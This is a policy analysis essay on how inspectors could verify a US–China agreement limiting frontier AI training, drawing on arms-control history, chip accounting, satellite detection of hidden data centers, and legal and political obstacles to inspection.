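1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*A* is what the inspecting side could get from a conflict after using what its inspectors had learned. The terms after it are what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Together with the current period, worth 1, these must not exceed the value of all the periods, on the right. Since *A* rises as the host opens up, this condition sets a maximum for openness, and so for τ. When a state cannot see enough from outside, a deal is possible only if

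τ(minimum) ≤ τ(maximum)

For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so all the periods together are worth 10. Without a deal, conflict would leave the inspecting side with 5 and the host with 3.5, and waste the remaining 1.5. Secret arming reduces the host's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success per period, and success would raise the host's expected payoff to 8. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the inspecting side would need at least a 41% chance of detecting it in each period. But if the inspectors' other discoveries raised their side's conflict payoff from 5 to more than about 5.7, no deal would hold, however reliably they detected cheating.

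Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing but cheating, the two sides could always find a deal without perfect monitoring, even where cheating was very tempting. Agreement is hard because inspectors also learn other things. How much they learn depends on how closely they must look and what other secrets are nearby. Verifying a ban on producing bomb material, for instance, requires visits to a few large plants, while verifying a ban on assembling bombs from it could require visits to many military bases.

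Counting chips is like verifying the ban on producing material, since chips sit in large buildings and inspectors can count them without learning how the owner trains models. Verifying the research ban is more like verifying the ban on assembly, because forbidden research looks like ordinary research and most of the evidence for it is in the same code and conversations that reveal the company's methods.

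The historical evidence fits the model fairly well. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal its shortage of supplies, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard." A government whose AI project was weaker than it claimed might have the same worry.

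In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The second round succeeded with narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Governments in each of those races also had other reasons to arm, so the trade-off does not explain all of that spending.

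Vaynman returned to the subject with Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which is about how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Harack and colleagues cite it as an example of work that found AI verification politically infeasible, and object that such work did not consider technology that can check a computation without exposing the data.

### How inspectors in Iraq lost their standing

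After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid most of its biological program for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The inspectors therefore also investigated how Iraq hid its weapons programs, which led them to its Special Security Office. That office both concealed the programs and protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without also learning about his security.

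Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security, such as the presidential palaces.

UNSCOM ran its own eavesdropping operation to learn what Iraq was hiding. Scott Ritter led the team investigating concealment. In a press account republished by Global Policy Forum, he said the team knew a great deal about presidential security but threw away any information about Saddam's personal safety. He also said the United States took over the operation in March 1998.

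Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes newspaper reports from January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the services' coded radio messages, but said UNSCOM had asked for it. American officials gave UNSCOM the parts of the intercepted messages that were relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

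A second, more damaging report came in March, when the Washington Post wrote that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, to listen to Iraqi commanders. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the operation reportedly had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The White House would not comment directly.

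Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October, before these reports appeared, but the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to regain access. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Russia called for its abolition. A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials worried the uproar could harm other UN disarmament work. UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the body that replaced UNSCOM was weaker and could not at first share classified information with intelligence agencies.

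American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is probably too confident, since Iraq had earlier deceived inspectors to protect real weapons and planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended. Still, inspectors can find it hard to tell whether a host is protecting itself or cheating. They would have the same doubt about an AI company that refused to show its training code, and the company could cite Iraq, or Iran's later accusations against the IAEA, as its reason.

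### Covering the equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit sample tests to checking whether relevant chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms to enter instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. The host cannot veto the inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it.

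Inspectors have often used similar limits on routine visits to chemical plants. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules have not been tested on a government under suspicion.

Inspecting rooms chosen at random keeps most of the site confidential but can miss small violations. If inspectors can open ten of 100 rooms, they have a 10% chance of finding a violation hidden in one room and a 42% chance if it is spread over five. Logging off computers and covering screens would limit inspectors more at an AI data center, where the evidence may be on the screen, than at a chemical plant, where they can still take a sample from a pipe beside a covered control panel.

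### Trusting the instruments

UNSCOM's cameras show why a host would want to examine every device inspectors bring. The two sides can agree on a list of approved equipment and ban everything else, including the inspectors' own phones. This reduces the risk of hidden devices, but a host that knows exactly what an instrument measures can also work out what it will miss.

Under joint custody, the instruments stay at the site under both sides' seals, and neither side can open them alone. The host worries that a device may send out secrets, while the inspecting side worries that the host has altered it to give false results. The two sides could buy 20 identical devices and let the inspecting side take ten at random to dismantle. If the host had altered two, the inspectors would have a 76% chance of picking at least one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 50%, and specialists might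 not recognize the alteration even after taking the device apart. Baker and colleagues suggest that cameras could watch the verification equipment as well as the chips.

An instrument can also hide its measurements and show only pass or fail. Chemical inspectors have an analyzer that can be set to show only whether a sample matches a list of relevant chemicals, so it does not reveal a company's other products. CargoScan came close to this by limiting its X-ray image to one part of a missile. For AI, the sealed room that Cankaya proposes would release only a verdict on the records of a training run.

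If an instrument reports only "pass" or "fail", inspectors cannot follow up anything odd. A "pass" does not show whether the host was well within the limit or just under it, and a "fail" gives inspectors little evidence to show anyone else. The host still risks revealing secrets, because inspectors can combine answers. With ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, they could narrow a secret number to about a thousandth of its possible range, so a host would want to approve the questions and limit their number.

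### Choosing who looks

When an instrument gives a result nobody can explain, someone may still have to look at the data. The human assessor proposed by Harack and colleagues could signal yes or no by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Companies such as Microsoft and Huawei already show governments their source code in controlled rooms.

A host cannot check that a person's memory is empty, as it can with a computer. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could be barred for some years from working for a government or a major AI company. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which the researchers acknowledge would be unworkable in most situations. Assessors could also see the most sensitive material early in the job, so that those secrets would be old by the time they left. The inspecting side would have to accept these assessors'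 verdict without hearing the reasons.

Staff from third countries would have less motive to pass secrets to the host's main rival. In principle, they could see everything and report only whether the host was complying. But Coe and Vaynman point out that the inspecting side may doubt that the staff would report a violation, and the host may fear that its rival has infiltrated them, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. Neutral countries with enough AI experts may also be hard to find. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a verifier, but Australia is a close American ally that shares intelligence with Washington, so China would have good reason to object.

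A joint body also has to protect secrets that governments share with it. Scher and colleagues want their treaty's technical body to receive tips from national intelligence services, so it would have to convince those services that their sources would be safe. Under their draft, the body would avoid collecting sensitive information wherever possible. UNSCOM's experience suggests that information should flow only from the agencies to the inspectors. The agencies might then share less, and inspectors would miss some of the best clues about where to look.

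### Moving military work elsewhere

Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centers beside military equipment or other sensitive assets, so that inspectors can visit the data centers without seeing those assets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed a similar logic. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives that a bomb would need. They think stricter monitoring might have made the deal impossible, because it could have revealed useful targets to the United States.

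Separating the civilian and military sites makes the civilian one easier to inspect, but inspectors can't see what happens at the military one. If a host with 100,000 chips could keep 5,000 for exempt military work, it could use those chips to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Inspectors might know how many chips were exempt without knowing what they were used for.

### An inspector that forgets

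An AI system could read a company's records, report whether they showed a violation, and then be erased. This would combine the wide reading AI Frontiers wants with the secrecy of a pass-or-fail instrument. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trusted could check complex questions without revealing the underlying data, but say this depends on the technology developing favorably.

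Each side would still have to trust a system whose workings nobody fully understands. Both could test it beforehand, but only on cases they thought of.

Even a reliable system would need human help. Suppose a company's AI agents write a billion words of logs a day, and the system reads them as a million passages of 1,000 words each. If it wrongly flagged one passage in 10,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. Either people would read those passages, which would expose some of the host's work, or the inspecting side would have to let the system decide which alarms to drop.

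### Does better analysis help?

Daley argues that better AI analysis would improve the detection of cheating but also reveal more of what the host wanted to keep private, so progress in AI will not simply make this trade-off easier. Suppose an inspectorate collects a year of power readings to look for hidden training. Better software might later detect a violation that earlier software had missed, but it might also reveal the size of the host's models and the timing of its experiments. The host would then ask to hand over less detailed data, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more access. Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

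Better analysis can reveal more from the same data, but it also lets inspectors learn the same amount from less. Inspectors who recognize only half the altered chips they examine need 600 checks to match 300 checks with perfect recognition, so a method that recognized every altered chip would halve the number of servers they had to open. Governments could use each improvement to collect less data instead of trying to detect more. Coe and Vaynman's model gives them a reason to do so, because detection only has to be good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

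That would take some restraint from the inspecting government. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) lists avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification. A government that insists on ruling out every conceivable violation will use better analysis to look harder, and Daley's cycle will continue.

The two sides could also agree that the analysis must take place at the host's site and that nobody may keep the raw records after a fixed date. Those rules would protect records that never leave the building, but they would do less to protect information that inspectors remember. An inspector may hear a remark that seems meaningless, and software may later find useful information in it by comparing it with a thousand others.

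## What if the forbidden training happens somewhere else?

Inspectors see only the site where they work. A host could let a rival's observers read every log at its best-known laboratory while training a forbidden model in a building they have never heard of. Iraq similarly pursued a secret weapons program while inspectors visited its declared sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips as a separate goal from checking known sites.

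The forbidden training might also take place abroad. American export controls generally let Chinese customers rent computing in other countries, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling. Third countries could also train their own models. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China kept to an agreement, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Outsiders often cannot tell who runs a foreign data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public sources to catalog 775 data center projects outside the United States and found no identifiable operator for 53% of them.

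### Following the chips

A search would probably start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping misuse of the chips inspectors know about, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the first two jobs to remain manageable as dangerous models come to need less computing, but not the third.

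New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, a component of frontier AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data center. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to cut off its supply of equipment.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers sites holding only 15% of the chips.

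Comparing import records with a physical count can reveal that chips are missing. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. An inspectorate that found such a gap would look at shipping papers and building permits, and hope that someone who had installed the chips would talk. A small site would be harder to find this way because it leaves fewer records and employs fewer people.

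### What a small gap could train

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If inspectors could not account for 1.5% of that stock, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would be missing. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the missing chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

The stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. A gap of 1.5% would then equal 600,000 H100s, which could finish the same run in under five days.

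The 1.5% is an assumption, but it can be compared with estimates of actual chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 in two ways, one based on cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales inside China. Its combined central estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's stock.

| Missing chips (H100-equivalents) | Basis | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
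|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 | 9.6 days |
| 600,000 | 1.5% of the projected stock in September 2026 | 4.8 days |
| 290,000 | Smuggled into China, low estimate | 10 days |
| 660,000 | Smuggled into China, central estimate | 4.4 days |
| 1.6 million | Smuggled into China, high estimate | 1.8 days |

The smuggled chips were hidden from American officials but not necessarily from Chinese ones, since selling them is legal in China. Beijing could find and declare many of them if it signed an agreement. Still, the estimate shows how far chips can end up from where the manufacturer's records put them.

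About 8,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. To enforce a limit of that size by ruling out a hidden run, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.02% of 40 million chips. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations, they could miss only 0.002%. The sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Manufacturers' ledgers would be far more precise, but probably not precise enough once chips had been resold, broken and scrapped for several years.

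Chip accounting therefore can't exclude a single hidden run, but it can still usefully limit the size of a hidden project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A gap of 600,000 in the accounting would hide about as much computing power as one leading developer had a year ago. The declared projects would still be much larger if an agreement only slowed AI development, but a hidden project of that size would have no competition if the agreement stopped frontier training.

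### Looking from above

The missing chips would also need a building, electricity and cooling. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figure for the power each H100 uses, 600,000 of them would draw about 780 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide in one place.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what an analyst can learn from ordinary satellite photographs of two sites. One was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that a data center's steel structures were complete. A photograph from April 3 showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but the photographs let outsiders check the claim.

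In Memphis, Tennessee, the analyst examined Colossus, a data center with 200,000 AI chips built by Musk's company xAI. A third substation looked about the same size as one that the local utility had labeled 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts. Counting cooling equipment gave a much rougher estimate for the whole site, between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. That range corresponds to about 150,000 to 385,000 H100 chips. Photographs taken from a chartered airplane also showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI had permits for 15.

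Both sites were already well known, so the study supports using satellites to check declarations more than using them to find undeclared sites. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too ordinary.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about finding large sites. They cite a program that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They say inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips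 if a state is trying to conceal them.

Recognizing a data center in a test image is easier than finding one across a whole country. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate.

Heat and electricity use could also help reveal a hidden data center. HotSat-2, a thermal-imaging satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests studying whether such images could reveal working data centers. Data centers draw a large, steady load day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Power companies' records would help only if the host government handed them over. A determined state could also avoid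 the grid altogether. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

The seabed is probably a poor place to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that an underwater site could get enough power and cooling for 100,000 H100s, but that technicians could not reach the chips to repair them. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Laying the power cable would also require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, most of which observers can track. A state would more likely build underground or disguise the data center as a factory.

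### One run across many small sites

A host could avoid large buildings by dividing its chips among many small ones. Developers already split training runs between a few large data centers, and Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model that way. Using many small sites with ordinary connections is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging adjustments to the model's weights. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on computers on three continents by exchanging adjustments only once every 100 steps. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for a frontier model.

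The connections between sites might not be the main obstacle. Suppose a host puts 600,000 chips in 60 buildings, with 10,000 in each, and trains a model with a trillion weights in 10,000 steps. The run would last less than five days, with each step taking about 42 seconds. Sending one full set of adjustments at 100 gigabits per second takes almost three minutes, so the sites could not exchange adjustments after every step. If they exchanged them once an hour, or about every 86 steps, sending would take up less than 5% of the time. It is less clear whether a model that size would learn well with so few exchanges.

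If the forbidden training happened somewhere else, inspectors posted at the largest data centers would miss it. Inspectors would have to cover much smaller sites, and there are many more of those. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Splitting the run also has a drawback for the host, since each building needs staff, deliveries and a cover story. If each of the 60 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the inspecting side would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a 1% chance at each site, it would still have a 45% chance. One discovery could also lead to others, since the sites would share suppliers and exchange large amounts of data on a regular schedule.

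### Demanding to see inside

A satellite image or an informant's tip has limited use until inspectors can enter the building. Challenge inspections can deter cheating because the host doesn't know which site its rival will name and can't easily clear one out at short notice. A site with 10,000 chips might have 1,250 servers, along with heavy cooling and power equipment. Removing them in 24 hours would be difficult, and the rival might spot the trucks. Refusing the visit would increase suspicion, although a host that isn't cheating might also refuse in order to protect other secrets.

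An inspection right deters more when inspectors have better leads. Suppose inspectors made all 20 visits allowed each year under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and neither government vetoed any. If analysts had a list of 1,000 suspicious buildings and only one was a hidden data center, visiting 20 at random would give inspectors a 2% chance of reaching it. If informants had narrowed the list to 40, the chance would be 50%.

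The same numbers show how a state could abuse the right to inspect. Even with a list of 40, at least 19 of the 20 visits would be to innocent sites. Command posts, weapons laboratories and codebreaking centers also use a lot of power and cooling, so an inspecting side that wanted to see one could easily find a plausible reason to list it. The host could not prove that the request was in bad faith, but it would have reason to suspect it, since the United States has used UN inspections to spy on Iraq.

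One remedy would be to limit inspectors to finding out whether the site has a large number of working AI chips. They can often do this from outside the sensitive rooms by measuring the incoming electricity and examining the cooling equipment. A base that can draw or generate only one megawatt cannot run 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to go further only where the power supply was large and the host could not explain it. The host might switch the chips off during the visit, so inspectors might have to leave a meter behind. A military host would dislike that because the readings could reveal when the base was busy.

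### How much could a state hide?

According to AI Frontiers, which proposed whole-lab inspection, the supply of chips is too concentrated for a state to hide much. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

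Skeptics answer that a forbidden run needs only a small part of the remainder. Besides smuggling, they point to domestic Chinese production, which foreign sales records do not cover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. If China held 10% of a 40-million-chip stock and left 5% of its share off the register, it would have 200,000 unregistered chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

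This route has limits. A shortage of memory restricts Huawei's output, and Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times China's domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work, which makes them harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and needs 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

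The concentration of supply is a good reason to think a state could not secretly match the world's largest AI developers. It is a much weaker reason to think a state could not secretly train one model, and it will weaken further as training requires less computing. If the computing needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s that needs 290 days to train a model today could train an equally capable one in about 32 days two years from now. A site with 1,000 chips and cooling similar to a supermarket's could then do it in less than eleven months. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow this decline. An agreement that relied on such restrictions would depend on how well inspectors could enforce them.

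## Would the United States and China admit each other's inspectors?

In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, down from about 20 in 1960. Inspectors would have examined suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and that inspections would have created opportunities for espionage.

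Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and five were secret tests. Three visits chosen at random would have had a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 55% chance. Whether either number was enough depended on how much risk a government would accept and on its domestic politics. President John F. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three visits because he believed the Americans would settle for that number.

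### What changed in Moscow

The Soviet position changed mainly under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In July 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That September, at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm, Moscow agreed to accept up to three inspections a year of military activities on its territory, at short notice and with no right of refusal. The INF Treaty followed 15 months later.

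Historians give different weight to the reasons. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and favored more openness at home. Satellites had already exposed much of what Soviet secrecy protected, and Soviet refusals had given American opponents of arms control one of their best arguments. Gottemoeller (2007) points out in *Looking Back* that the treaty also removed a whole class of American nuclear missiles from Europe, part of a long-standing Soviet goal, while NATO got rid of the accurate missiles aimed at it. She concludes that a treaty need not treat both sides alike, but each must see the result as good for its own security.

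Better inspection technology explains little of this change, since CargoScan did not yet exist when Moscow agreed to inspections. For AI, it is therefore more useful to ask what Washington and Beijing would each gain by admitting inspectors.

### Where the two governments stand

The recent public commitments on AI by the United States and China fall well short of inspection. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials had just held a first round of talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both governments' announcements side by side. The passages provide for exchanging views on "risks and benefits"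 and do not mention inspectors. They also use different names for the technology, with the White House calling it "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calling it AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. An inspector at a data center could hardly check compliance, because the evidence would be in military command posts.

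Trump has been willing to discuss risks but hostile to binding rules. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Bloomberg quoted Trump as telling the leaders there that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." A president who opposes regulation at home could still want to inspect Chinese laboratories, but a reciprocal agreement would also let Chinese inspectors into American ones.

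The strongest American pressure for something more has come from inside the industry. On July 28, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for the ability to slow down. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed its message, but a company can do that without agreeing to admit Chinese officials. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the appeal gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

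Researchers and advocacy groups wrote the detailed proposals for foreign inspectors discussed so far, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Those proposals would require both governments to accept far more than they have announced.

### What is known of the Chinese side

China has expressed more support than the United States for international AI rules, but its statements strongly emphasize sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. The initiative calls for testing AI according to its level of risk and for discussing a new international body under the United Nations, but it contains no plan for inspections.

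China's record in arms control suggests that it is wary of foreign inspectors but does not refuse them outright. It accepts inspections of its chemical plants. But in negotiating the 1996 treaty on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, it insisted that inspections of suspected tests require a vote in favor. The treaty requires 30 of the 51 votes on its council, whereas a challenge inspection of a chemical site goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. China also keeps the size of its nuclear arsenal secret.

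A dispute over audits shows how Beijing can come to accept American inspectors. For more than a decade, it refused to let inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, see the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued for three more years. Beijing signed an agreement allowing inspections in August 2022, and that autumn more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the files. The regulator said it had obtained complete access. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies had announced they would leave the New York exchange, perhaps to keep inspectors from seeing their future files.

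Beijing gave way when refusing carried a clear penalty and when it could keep the most sensitive companies out of the arrangement. It might value access to American chips as much as access to American investors, but Washington is restricting that access rather than offering it in exchange for inspections. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own supply. If China continues to do so, access to American chips will give Washington less to bargain with.

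Chinese law would probably not be the obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and the revised espionage law of 2023 covers documents and data that bear on national security. But the government signing the agreement could also grant approval or change the laws, and a Chinese company would have little chance of stopping it in court.

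### What American law would require

An American president would have less freedom, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate has accepted intrusive inspections before, though by narrower margins since the Cold War.

| Treaty | Inspections | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | None | 80–19 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Visits and resident inspectors | 93–5 |
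| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Visits, including to private plants | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Visits to suspected test sites | 48–51 |
| New START, 2010 | Visits to military bases | 71–26 |

Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary law, as it did for a 1972 agreement limiting long-range missiles. That would take simple majorities in both houses, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a vote that needs 60 senators. A president could make a political commitment alone, but the next president could drop it as easily as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal. Neither government would want to open its laboratories under an agreement that might end after a US election.

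The US Constitution also limits what the two governments can promise. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, and a treaty cannot override it. The Supreme Court has long held that government inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private business. For a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant from a judge without showing that the owner probably broke the law, if they chose the site under a neutral plan.

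Congress applied these rules to foreign inspectors in 1998, when it passed the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials first ask a company for consent. If it refuses, they seek an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The law also lets companies sue the US government for losses that inspectors cause, which matters to a company with trade secrets on the premises.

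The same law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not provide. Critics warned that other countries could copy the exception. The Chinese government would notice if Congress put a similar clause in an AI law.

Routine visits to count chips would fit this system fairly well, but challenge inspections would fit badly. The evidence for one might be a tip from a Chinese intelligence service, which would not want to explain its source to an American judge. The judge would also have to decide quickly to meet the 24-hour deadline in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

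Resident observers raise a different problem, because Congress wrote the 1998 law for visits. A warrant to look around a plant is a poor basis for watching a company for years or reading its employees' messages. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress could try to make AI the fifth, or it could require a license for large training runs and make inspection a condition of the license. Companies would probably challenge either approach in court. Hercules, the Utah missile contractor, cooperated, so its example offers little guidance on what would happen if a company refused.

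### Who gains from looking

The country that leads in AI has more secrets to protect from inspectors and less to learn by inspecting its rival, though Daley adds that the trailing country might welcome a warning system. IFP estimated the American lead at about eight months, based on the United States having roughly ten times as much computing power as China. If inspectors' discoveries saved Chinese developers three months of work, the lead would shrink by more than a third.

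American officials think talks are possible only because the United States is ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. IFP similarly wants to widen the lead, to more than two years in the best case, by tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them. The United States could then be more careful and would have more leverage in negotiations. The same three months would use up only an eighth of a two-year lead.

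A larger lead would also make Washington more tempted to finish the race alone, which weakens this argument. Beijing would see the tighter controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and might doubt that Washington wanted the leverage to reach a mutual agreement. The lead may also be shrinking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A small, uncertain lead is closer to the conditions under which Daley thinks both sides might want warning of each other's progress.

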